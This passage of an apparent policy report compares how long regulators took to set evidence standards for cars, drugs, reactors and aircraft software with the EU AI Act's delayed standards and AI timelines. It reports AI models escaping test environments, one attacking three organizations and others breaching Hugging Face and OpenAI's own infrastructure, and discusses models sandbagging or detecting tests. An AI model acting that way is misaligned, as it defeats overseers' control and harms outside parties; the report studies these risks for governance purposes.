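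Extra fuel has a legitimate engineering purpose, and carmakers would probably have used some of it whatever the test contained. Another setting looks more suspicious because it fits the test so well. Two of the cars saved fuel at high speed by giving the engine extra air, which increased their emissions of nitrogen oxides. One of them, a Custom Cruiser, never entered this mode during the federal test. In a 23-minute trial of faster driving, it spent almost six minutes in this mode and emitted just over half of its nitrogen oxides during that time. The EPA did not accuse anyone of cheating. A company that tunes its engines for fuel economy while checking only the official emissions result could arrive at the same setting without intending to deceive anyone.

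### The supplemental test

The EPA's *Final Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* appeared on 22 October 1996, more than four years after Congress's deadline. The EPA kept the old test and added two others. One was a ten-minute drive with hard acceleration and high speeds, and the other simulated the start of a trip on a hot day with the air conditioning on. Carmakers had to apply the new requirements to 40% of their cars and lighter trucks in the 2000 model year, 80% in 2001 and all of them in 2002. Heavier pickups and vans had until 2004.

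The EPA expected the change to reduce emissions from these vehicles by 2% for hydrocarbons other than methane, 11% for carbon monoxide and 9% for nitrogen oxides. In its 1995 proposal, it had predicted 8%, 18% and 14%. The proposal included a restart after an hour's stop, which the EPA dropped from the final version. Dropping it probably explains much of the smaller benefit for hydrocarbons, because they rise most after such stops. The EPA also left out hills, because its surveys had not recorded slopes accurately enough.

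Some of these gaps were deliberate compromises. The EPA had built a longer driving cycle that represented fast and aggressive driving more faithfully, but it included so much steady cruising that the agency thought it was not worth the extra laboratory time. The agency preferred a shorter test that concentrated on the driving most likely to expose poor emission controls. This was a reasonable way to find badly designed engines, but manufacturers still knew the new test's exact speed trace in advance.

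The dates give very different lags:

| End point | Year | Years from the 1970 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Written test for the new limits | 1971 | Less than 1 |
| Complete test in routine use, for 1975 models | 1974 | 4 |
| Supplemental test published | 1996 | 26 |
| Supplemental test applied to all new cars, from 2002 models | 2001 | 31 |

1974 is a reasonable date for an accepted standard, although 1971 is arguable because companies were already using the same speed trace to certify 1972 models. The 1996 test was the first that regulators had checked against real driving and corrected. Even if the correction was incomplete, 26 years is the best figure for a field-checked standard.

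Most of those 26 years passed before Congress ordered the comparison. The EPA then had useful survey data within about two years and a final rule within six. The 1996 test also needed better rollers, so the EPA could not have run it in 1971. But a driving survey in the 1970s could at least have shown how much the original test left out.

The amendments therefore forced companies to develop cleaner cars but did not require anyone to improve the test. The first test grew out of work California had begun in the 1960s, and correcting it took a separate order. Companies that can already pass a test have little reason to pay for a harder one, although carmakers did contribute money, cars and data once the review was under way.

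### Volkswagen's software

Europe had its own laboratory test, with even gentler acceleration than the American one. Between 2000 and 2014 the European Union (EU) cut its nitrogen oxide limit for new diesel cars from 500 milligrams per kilometer to 80. Emissions measured on the road fell much less. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, reported that diesel cars built to the newest standard emitted about seven times the limit on average, or roughly 560 milligrams per kilometer.

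The European Commission set up a working group in January 2011 to develop a test for real driving. By then, engineers could measure exhaust with portable analyzers that fit in or behind a car. The group was still working when measurements with such analyzers exposed Volkswagen's diesel cars, the best-known case of a product built to pass a test.

Researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on American roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, though both passed on laboratory rollers. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing a *defeat device*, a feature that makes emission controls less effective in normal use than in a test. The company's software monitored the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the official procedure,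 the software turned the emission controls fully on. At other times it let the car emit up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

American rules had long banned defeat devices, and in its 1995 proposal the EPA asked whether more sophisticated vehicle computers had made its wording on them out of date. But the supplemental test could not have stopped these devices. Adding hard acceleration made laboratory testing more realistic but no harder for software to recognize, because the car was still on rollers and following a fixed trace. AI developers face a similar difficulty with models that can tell when they are being tested.

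### Testing on the road

The EU's on-road test became binding for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. A driver takes the car through a town, along country roads and onto a motorway for 90 to 120 minutes, with a portable analyzer connected to the exhaust pipe. Traffic, hills and weather make each trip different, so there is no fixed speed pattern for software to recognize. But the rules limit the temperature, altitude and style of driving, and a company could still tune its cars to pollute more outside those limits.

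The EU did not require cars to meet the laboratory limit on the road. It multiplied the limit by a *conformity factor*, which was 2.1 at first:

80 mg/km × 2.1 = 168 mg/km

The Commission's reasons were that portable analyzers are less accurate than laboratory equipment and that companies needed time to redesign their cars. The first reason justifies some allowance but hardly one of 110%, and the factor fell to 1.5 for new models in 2020. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, arguing that the Commission had no power to weaken a limit set by the EU's legislators. A court agreed with them in 2018, but a higher court overturned the decision in 2022, ruling that the cities had no right to bring the case.

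Even with the allowance, the new rule was much stricter in practice. It required cars to emit no more than 168 milligrams on the road, less than a third of the roughly 560 that diesels had been emitting under a nominal limit of 80. Diesel models approved under the on-road rules have emitted far less than their predecessors, and in many tests less than 80.

### Whether the flawed test was good enough

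Defenders of early, imperfect tests can point to much cleaner exhaust. In 1973 the EPA estimated that cars without emission controls emitted 8.7 grams of hydrocarbons and 87 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. By 1993, according to the EPA, a warmed-up converter in good condition could remove more than 98% of the hydrocarbons, 99% of the carbon monoxide and 90% of the nitrogen oxides that reached it.

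The error in the American test was small by comparison. The EPA estimated that real driving added 2.8 grams of carbon monoxide per mile to what the test predicted for well-maintained, warmed-up cars. Take a car that just met the limit of 3.4 grams:

3.4 + 2.8 = 6.2 grams per mile

That is almost twice the limit but 93% less than an uncontrolled car emitted, compared with the 96% reduction implied by the test alone. Waiting until 1996 for a more realistic test would have meant another two decades of much dirtier cars. The calculation leaves out cold restarts and badly maintained cars, but neither is likely to reverse the conclusion.

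European diesels are a weaker example for the defense. Their nitrogen oxide limit fell by 84% between 2000 and 2014, but their emissions on the road fell by only about 40%. They probably differed from American gasoline cars because of what companies had to do to pass the test. The practical way for a gasoline car to pass was with a converter, which, once hot, cleans the exhaust on most roads whether or not the trip resembles the test. Diesel controls for nitrogen oxides can use extra fuel or wear out parts, and software can turn them down, so a company could save money by running them fully only in the laboratory.

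Regulators got a car test quickly because exhaust is easy to collect and weigh, and a short drive on rollers was a convenient proxy for everyday driving. Once sales depended on the test, companies had a reason to improve their results on it, and the official figures didn't show which improvements occurred only in the laboratory. A flawed test does the most good when the cheapest way to pass it also cuts emissions on the road, but regulators can't count on that. They discovered the gap between laboratory and road emissions only by measuring cars in a way that manufacturers had not designed them to pass.

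## The EU AI Act: a mandate whose technical standards are still being written

American regulators could draw on years of exhaust testing when they wrote their car emissions test. The EU had much less to build on when its Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act set general requirements and left the technical detail to standards bodies, which missed two deadlines. In 2026 the EU postponed some of the Act's main duties, partly because the standards were late.

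### How a general duty becomes a technical standard

Many of the Act's requirements apply to *high-risk* systems, such as AI used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants, for example, must manage the program's risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not specify what level is appropriate for such a program or how to measure its accuracy.

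EU product law usually fills such gaps with *harmonized standards*, technical documents that the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks European standards bodies to write. For AI, these bodies are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organizations. A committee writes a draft, the members and the public comment on it during the enquiry stage, and the members then normally hold a formal vote. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks the published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

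Companies may prove compliance without following the standard. But if no standard exists, each company has to devise its own proof, and each assessor has to judge evidence that is hard to compare with other companies'.

The European Commission's current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and the procedure for assessing compliance. Where applicable, the standards must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". They must also reflect the state of the art. The Commission defined this as accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage". CEN and CENELEC were therefore supposed to write down existing methods.

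### Two missed deadlines

The Commission first requested the standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC had formed a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. In September 2024 they reported significant delays. By April 2025 they expected to finish in 2026, according to *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025).

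In June 2025 the Commission updated the request to match the final Act and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, confirms that CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too. The committee does not seem to have been working toward that date. Its presentation to national officials that September, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gave the deadline as August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to take effect. It projected the first standards for the second half of 2026, so companies would have received them at about the time they had to comply, or later.

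In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

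One standard, EN 18286, has completed the process. It covers *quality management*, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests, documents and monitors its products. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July and took legal effect as a harmonized standard on 14 October. The other requested standards were still in development in October. JTC 21 has published other documents, including a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, but these do not give companies a presumption of compliance.

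Two important CEN-CENELEC drafts reached the enquiry stage in May 2026: *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1*, which covers logging. The catalogue lists 30 May 2027 as the logging standard's publication date. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to the Official Journal. At that pace, the logging standard would take legal effect around the end of August 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. That may be optimistic, since the logging draft reached the enquiry stage more than 15 months after its due date.

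### Why the standards are late

The committee told national officials that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind. Agreement took time because participants came from more than 20 countries and represented companies, researchers, consumers and campaign groups. Many of the experts had never drafted a standard.

More staff and simpler procedures could help with those problems, but the science behind some of the requested standards is also unsettled. Smith, who writes about AI standards, pointed out that the regulator had asked for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". The European Files, a policy magazine, likewise reported that topics such as trustworthiness lacked maturity or scientific consensus. This makes it hard for the committee to rely on accepted good practice, as the request required.

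The order in which the standards are appearing fits this explanation. Companies in many industries already follow quality management standards, so the committee had existing standards to work from when it wrote EN 18286. It had less to draw on for measuring the robustness of an AI system. But one finished standard is weak evidence, and the others may just have had slower working groups.

Some of the decisions are also political. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, noted that the standards bodies must make "discretionary choices" about how much protection of safety and fundamental rights is appropriate. For example, no experiment can determine how many qualified applicants a hiring program may wrongly reject. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, called for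 more openness about how the standards bodies make these choices. Small drafting groups and skipped votes save time but make this openness harder to achieve.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to speed up European standard-setting in general, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Faster procedures would shorten drafting and voting but would not supply a missing test method.

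### The Digital Omnibus

The EU moved the Act's deadlines in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have applied:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
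| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission first proposed to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, according to the *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and those that help write the standards cannot delay their own duties by working slowly. However, the standards may again be unfinished when the date arrives.

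Legislators' main justification for the delay was that the lack of standards and guidance would raise compliance costs too much to make keeping the original date worthwhile. Many national authorities were not ready either. The Commission had contributed to the lack of guidance by missing its February 2026 deadline for clarifying which systems count as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026). *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, from the German technology industry association Bitkom, had called for a longer extension of 24 months and for standards based on existing industry practice where possible.

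There are also good reasons to object to the delay. The duties don't legally depend on the standards, and a company can keep logs or test a hiring program for bias without a harmonized standard. During the delay, people who apply for jobs or deal with the police go without the Act's main protections against faulty systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) warns that failures and biased decisions by such systems can "deeply ruin lives".

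The postponement will also let more companies avoid the duties after 2027. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems that reach the market during the extra 16 months can also qualify for this exemption. The 1962 American drug law was stricter, because it gave old products only a two-year grace period.

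The delay is easiest to defend for standards that are nearly finished, because a few more months of drafting could spare thousands of companies from inventing their own methods. It is harder to defend for properties that nobody knows how to measure, since there may still be no way to measure them in December 2027. For those, the EU could have kept the original date and adopted an interim rule, such as requiring a documented assessment by the company.

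### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for *general-purpose models*, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The most capable of these models can pose what the Act calls *systemic risk*. Developers of such models must assess and reduce that risk and evaluate the models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested harmonized standards for them, according to the European Parliament's briefing.

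The Commission relies for now on the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025. Developers of models with systemic risk who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks in particular: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must evaluate what a model can do and what it tends to do, and try to prevent it from deliberately underperforming in the tests. They must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

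Before releasing a model, the developer writes a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and is close to a safety case. But the Code lets developers choose most of the tests and set their own thresholds for acceptable risk, so two companies could use different evidence to reach the same conclusion.

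Other commitments concern how a company organizes itself. One requires a developer to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking its risks, to give the people responsible enough staff, money and computing power, and to promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and provides a detailed checklist. The Commission published it more than a year after the Code, so even the organizational duties needed further explanation.

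The Digital Omnibus confirmed that developers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but that the Code does not give them the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonized standard. The Code is therefore an interim rule, and arguably a first written standard for general-purpose models.

### Enforcement and the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

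Two incidents may soon test these powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

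It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both occurred during testing. Bloomberg's sources said that the Commission could still treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers had already disputed the Act's reach in October, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have little power over a dangerous model until its developer is ready to sell it, even if the developer already uses it internally.

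The Commission could penalize either company without settling how to measure alignment, because it would only need to show that the company had assessed or reduced a risk inadequately. The incidents are evidence that these models did things their developers had not intended. But although the Commission can evaluate models, it has no test that could show a model is aligned.

### What the evidence would show

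None of these documents would establish that a model is aligned. They differ in how much they reveal about the model itself:

| Document | Evidence | What good results would show |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Procedures and records for design, testing and monitoring | The company has an orderly process |
| Requested standards on accuracy and robustness | Measurements of how well a system performs its task and copes with errors | The system works under the tested conditions |
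| Code of Practice | Evaluations of capabilities and tendencies, with a report justifying release | The model behaved acceptably in tests, and the company has explained its decision |

Like DO-178, the aircraft software standard, EN 18286 sets requirements for how a company works. But it provides even less direct evidence about the software itself, because DO-178 also requires detailed tests of each program. A company could follow EN 18286 carefully and still build a hiring program that ranks people badly, although its procedures should help it notice the problem.

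The accuracy standard will come closer to measuring the product. The Commission defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and companies must choose suitable measures, declare the results and show that they are reliable. That could work well for a hiring program with a narrow task, but it is less useful for a general-purpose agent, which may get thousands of different tasks and may act differently when it detects a test.

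The Code comes closest to addressing alignment because it covers loss of control and a model's tendencies. Its evaluations could reveal a misaligned model if it misbehaved during them, but the Code provides no agreed method for showing that a model's good behavior during evaluations would continue elsewhere.

### The lag so far

The lag is unfinished, so most of these figures are minimums as of 6 December 2026:

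| End point | Date | Years from the Act, August 2024 | Years from the first request, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 adopted | July 2026 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| EN 18286 takes legal effect | October 2026 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| All requested high-risk standards | Unfinished | More than 2.3 | More than 3.5 |
| Accepted standard for high-risk systems | December 2027 at the earliest | At least 3.3 | At least 4.5 |
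| Harmonized standards for general-purpose models | Not yet requested | More than 2.3 | Not applicable |

August 2024 is the natural starting point because the Act created the mandate then, but counting from that date understates how long the work has taken, since the standards bodies had received their request 14 months earlier. No standard for high-risk systems can count as accepted before December 2027, when the duties begin, because regulators cannot routinely apply it until then. Acceptance will probably take longer, because authorities and courts will need cases to decide.

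The Code for general-purpose models appeared within a year of the Act, which is fast for a first written standard. Whether it becomes accepted depends partly on how the Commission uses it in cases like those of OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no lag to measure yet for alignment itself, because the Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but not to prove that a model is aligned.

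## The four intervals compared, and what made them long or short

The EU has been waiting a little over two years for its AI standards, less time than most older fields took. By the most defensible dates, American regulators took between 4 and 44 years to get from a mandate to an accepted standard for cars, drugs, aircraft software and reactors. The table also includes other defensible dates. Numbers in parentheses are years from the start date. Where there are two possible start dates, the numbers follow the order of the dates.

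| Field | Start | First written standard | Accepted standard | Field-checked standard | Interim rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1962 or 1938 | 1970 (8 or 32) | 1973 (11 or 35) | 1985 (23 or 47) | Opinions of reviewers and expert panels |
| Reactors: surviving listed accidents | 1954 | 1962 (8) | 1971 (17) or 1974 (20) | 1988 at the earliest (34) | Distance from towns |
| Reactors: probability of an accident | 1954 | 1975 study (21) or 1995 policy (41) | 1995 (41), 1998 (44) or 2004 (50) | None for the overall figure | The list of accidents, with safety margins |
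| Aircraft software | About 1978, or 1970 | 1981 (3 or 11) or 1982 (4 or 12) | 1982 (4 or 12) or 1992 (14 or 22) | None | Evidence of how companies wrote the code |
| Car emissions | End of 1970 | 1971 (under 1) | 1971 (under 1) or 1974 (4) | 1996 (26) | None for the test, though Congress postponed the limits |
| EU AI Act (unfinished) | 2024 or 2023 | 2026, for quality management only (1.9 or 3.1) | December 2027 at the earliest (3.3 or 4.5) | None yet | Later deadlines and a voluntary code |

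Reactors have two rows because the regulator accepted evidence that a plant could survive certain accidents long before it accepted estimates of how likely an accident was. The 1975 entry is a study, which did not tell companies what to submit. The 1988 entry, a generous choice, is the NRC's request that every plant look for its own weaknesses. It came nine years after the accident at Three Mile Island showed that the list of accidents plants had to be shown to survive was incomplete.

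Aircraft software has no field-checked date because nobody has corrected DO-178 against a measured failure rate. Its first date is slightly uncertain, since the FAA circular that introduced DO-178 to companies gives November 1981 and Rushby gives 1982. The 1996 correction to the car test was partial. Congress had named altitude among the conditions the test should reflect, but the EPA did not require cars to meet the new limits at high altitude. The EPA also kept the old drive, which is still called "the conventional test" in federal rules reprinted by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher.

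Most of the interim rules relied on expert judgment. Robert O'Neill told the FDA that the country had practiced "opinion-based medicine" before 1962, when an advertisement might simply show a doctor praising a drug. Interim rules can also last a long time. The NRC could not quickly replace its older rules, so it has added risk estimates in steps, under plans begun in 1994, 2000 and 2007.

### How much the dates matter

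The same four cases can be used to argue that accepted standards come quickly or slowly, because the choice of start and end dates alone can make the typical lag almost four times as long. The latest start dates and earliest end dates give lags of under 1 year for cars, 4 years for software, 11 for drugs and 17 for reactors, with a median of 7.5. Dates chosen to lengthen the lags give 4, 22, 35 and 50 years, with a median of 28.5.

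Using the dates that are easiest to defend, the lag was 4 years for cars, 11 for drugs, 14 for software, and either 20 or 44 for reactors, depending on what the reactor evidence was supposed to show. The choice of reactor figure changes the longest lag but not the median, which is 12.5 years.

For drugs, the main dispute is over when to start counting. Nightingale points out that the FDA considered effectiveness when it judged safety under the 1938 law, which strengthens the case for starting that year. The later date is still better for measuring from a law that requires a particular kind of evidence. The AI Act has a similar problem. The Commission proposed it in 2021, according to the European Parliament, and the standards bodies formed their AI committee that year. Counting from then would add about three years to a lag that has not yet ended.

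Drugs took 23 years to reach a field-checked standard and cars took 26, even though only cars had a test right away. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the FDA learned about misleading doses from the applications it reviewed, while the EPA found the gaps in its test because Congress ordered it to look.

### Five possible explanations

| Possible explanation | Cars | Drugs | Aircraft software | Reactors |
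|---|---|---|---|---|
| A method existed before the mandate | Yes | Yes | Not for failure rates | No |
| Regulators could measure the property directly | Yes | Yes, in a controlled trial | No | No |
| Failures were frequent and survivable | Yes | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| Courts or industry resisted | The limits more than the test | Strongly | Somewhat | Mainly inside the regulator |
| Companies could build the product to pass | Easily | Mostly by designing the trial | Partly | Partly |
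| Years to an accepted standard | 4 | 11 | 14 | 20 or 44 |

Two of the four cases fit the idea that a standard comes sooner when a method already exists. California had tested exhaust for years before 1970, and the EPA published its test within six months of the law. Nuclear engineers lacked usable data and an accepted way of assessing risk until the late 1960s, according to the NRC, and their standard took decades. Drugs fit less well. The controlled trial was 14 years old when Congress required it, and voluntary bodies such as the American Medical Association's Council on Drugs had already set testing standards, according to an FDA history, but the FDA still took eight years to write a definition. Software is an exception in the other direction. No method could measure the failure rate that the FAA wanted, yet a written standard appeared within about four years.

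Accepted standards arrived in order of how easily results could be measured. Exhaust came first because it is easy to measure, followed by drugs, whose effects are harder to isolate. Reactors and software came last, since nobody can observe enough reactor accidents or catastrophic software failures to measure their rates. Ease of measurement does not explain the corrections well, however. The EPA took three years longer to correct its exhaust test than the FDA took to correct its dosing trials, because an accurate laboratory reading does not show whether the test conditions resemble those on the road. Ease of measurement also does not explain why software had a written standard sooner than drugs did.

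Regulators can learn from failures if there are enough of them and people survive to report what happened. Reactor experts could not settle how often emergency shutdown systems fail, partly because they had so few failures to study. Wellock reports that the issue stayed unresolved for 15 years after 1969. But people learn little from even frequent failures without a good comparison. Latchum quotes a pediatrician, Charles May, who told senators that doctors had trusted leeches "for hundreds of years" before anyone evaluated them scientifically. Those doctors had many patients but no control groups. Cars emitted extra pollution whenever their drivers accelerated hard, but regulators went two decades without measuring how often drivers did this.

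**Resistance.** Drug companies fought the FDA's definition in court, although they had accepted the principle behind it. Before the 1962 law passed, Eugene Beesley, president of Eli Lilly and chairman of the industry's trade association, told senators that companies should have to submit substantial evidence that new drugs worked. The dispute was mainly about drugs already on sale, and by 1969 there were about five identical or similar products for every drug with an approved application. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the Supreme Court wrote that "only paralysis would result" if the FDA had to fight over each product in court. But these lawsuits account for only about the last four of the 11 years, and the 1969 injunctions pushed the FDA into publishing a definition.

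Resistance explains even less elsewhere. Carmakers fought the emissions limits in the 1970s, but in the 1990s they helped to correct the test. They ran 32 newer vehicles through the EPA's faster driving cycle and retested six of them after one set of air-conditioning tests used the wrong humidity. At the AEC, the most stubborn opponent of the reactor study was a commissioner, James Ramey, who passionately supported nuclear power. He said, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it", and the commission approved the full study only when he gave way in May 1973.

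Aviation also had a long dispute. *The Effect of Regulation 25.1309 on Aircraft Design and Maintenance* (1983) reported much controversy over the use of probabilities in the 13 years since the 1970 rule. The FAA accepted DO-178 despite this controversy. RTCA issued DO-178B in December 1992, and the FAA recognized it on 11 January 1993 in a circular, *Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautic, Inc. Document RTCA/DO-178B* (1993). This later approval may have been quick because companies and regulators write RTCA's standards together.

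**Building to the test** helps explain how long a misleading standard survives, but explains little about when the standard arrives. If anything, companies may accept a test sooner when they know they can pass it. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently when tested on rollers. A drug can't do that in a trial, but its maker can design the trial to make the drug look better than it is. Standards can also mislead for decades without any such effort. The misleading dosing trials seem to have been an honest mistake, and the FDA still took until 1985 to correct them.

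Another explanation that fits at least as well as these five is that the lag depended heavily on what evidence the regulator would accept. The EPA accepted a 7.5-mile drive on rollers, the AEC accepted calculations for a list of accidents, and the FAA accepted records of how companies wrote and checked their code. Each of these was easier to obtain than evidence of the property that mattered. When the nuclear regulator wanted the probability of an accident instead, the lag more than doubled. Only the FDA set a standard that measured the required property fairly directly without waiting decades, and it could do so because researchers had already invented the controlled trial.

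The AI Act's first finished standard fits this pattern, since it covers how a company manages its work. But four fields are too few to show that the pattern is the right rule. Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, and four fields cover at most four of those combinations, so many different rules would fit all four fields.

### What the four cases leave out

These fields are in the comparison because each eventually produced a standard. A legislator estimating how long a new mandate will take also needs to know about mandates that never produced one. If there were four of those, half of the eight mandates would have no standard, and the median lag would rise from 12.5 years to an unknown figure longer than any of the four intervals here.

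Even the four fields include failures of this kind. The 1938 requirement to test drugs for safety produced no accepted standard in 24 years, and the one-in-a-billion limit for software still has no accepted test. We count drugs and software as successes because regulators later changed the law or asked for different evidence. Wellock warns of a related bias in histories of reactor risk assessment, which present its rise as "a narrative of inevitability" and pass over decades of frustration.

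Selection could also make the lags look longer than is typical. When a legislature requires a property that engineers already know how to test, the standard may follow so easily that historians write little about it. Drugs, reactors and aircraft get attention because they were difficult cases and people died. We don't know which bias is larger, so we can't correct for either.

### Years of waiting and years of work

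Much of the delay came from a lack of urgency. In 1967, according to Wellock, an industry group thought that research into extreme reactor accidents was unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". In early 1971 the AEC planned a study of accident probabilities with a few staff members and about $200,000, but the staff were busy with license applications and made no progress. WASH-1400, the study that eventually followed, had nearly 60 experts and several million dollars, and took about three and a half years.

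Aviation offers a cleaner comparison because two regulators received the same advice. A joint working group recommended changes to rule 25.1309 and its European equivalent. According to the FAA, Europe's regulator adopted them in October 2003. The FAA completed its own revision in August 2024, almost 21 years later. Technical difficulty can't explain much of that gap, since Europe's regulator had already written the rule.

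The work went much faster for drugs after the 1969 injunctions and for cars after Congress's 1990 order. So the historical lags are not minimums, and a government in a hurry might take less time.

Some of the time before the serious effort was useful, though. Rasmussen's team used fault trees, which had existed only since 1962, and data from reactors that had not been running in 1954. In the late 1960s Hanauer doubted that anyone could yet estimate accident probabilities, because analysts might overlook some kinds of failure, their models might not match real accidents, and they had too little data on how often parts failed. More money would have helped with some of these problems, but progress also depended on reactors running for longer.

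Calendar years therefore reflect both labor, which a government can buy, and experience with the product, which accumulates only as people use it. Sixty people working for three years provide at most 180 person-years of labor, which would take a team of three 60 years. But confirming that a shutdown failure had a one in ten million chance would take what Wellock calls "generations of operating experience", however many analysts the regulator hired.

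How fast a product changes also matters. Rushby notes that new generations of aircraft arrive 10 or 20 years apart, which lets a "rather ponderous" process for updating standards keep pace. AI companies release new models every few months. An AI standard that took 14 years to settle would have to apply to systems very different from those its authors had studied.

### A range for a new field

Even a fair sample of four would not tell us much. If the four fields were a random draw from all mandates, and a new mandate came from the same population, the new lag would be equally likely to fall into any of the five gaps around the four known ones:

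chance of a lag longer than all four = 1 ÷ (4 + 1) = 20%

There would also be a 20% chance of a lag shorter than all four, so the new lag would fall between the shortest and the longest only 60% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater because the sample was not random.

Software and reactors are better guides than cars and drugs to how long standards take for a property that nobody can yet measure, because cars and drugs had a usable method from the start. Software and reactor regulators took between 4 and 20 years to accept evidence of something easier to show, such as that software was developed carefully or that a reactor would survive a list of specified accidents. They took more than 40 years to accept estimates of reactor risk, and they still have no accepted way to measure the failure rate of critical software.

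Alignment has no accepted measurement either. A reasonable first guess is therefore that an accepted standard will take 5 to 20 years if it relies on substitute evidence, and 40 years or more if it requires demonstrating alignment itself, if anyone finds a way to do that. These figures come from only two fields, so direct evidence about progress in AI verification should count for more than the historical range.

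## When the evidence would be needed: AI timelines set against the historical lags

A standard of evidence that takes 5 to 20 years could arrive in time or far too late, depending on how quickly AI develops. Forecasters' dates differ by decades, partly because they are predicting different events. Few predict the event that matters most here, the first time a system could do permanent harm.

### The date of need

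Regulators need a way to establish alignment before a misaligned system could do irreversible harm. This date of need arrives when developers can no longer be certain that they could intervene. Some harm may happen earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. The agents had done something OpenAI did not want, but the company could still intervene.

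*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes several events that people mean by "AI timelines". These include the arrival of a system with some capability, its effects on the physical world, the automation of AI research, and a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The evidence would be needed before the point of no return, because a test is useful only while someone can still act on a bad result. It could also be needed before AI has changed the economy much, since a company can build a dangerous system before many customers have used it.

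The evidence could be needed before any public release, because AI companies use their strongest models internally first. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), says that companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones and run them with far more computing power. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Some of those agents write the code for training and testing later models, so a misaligned one could do damage months before anybody outside the company had access to it. A law that required evidence only at public launch would miss this period, and lawyers already dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers it.

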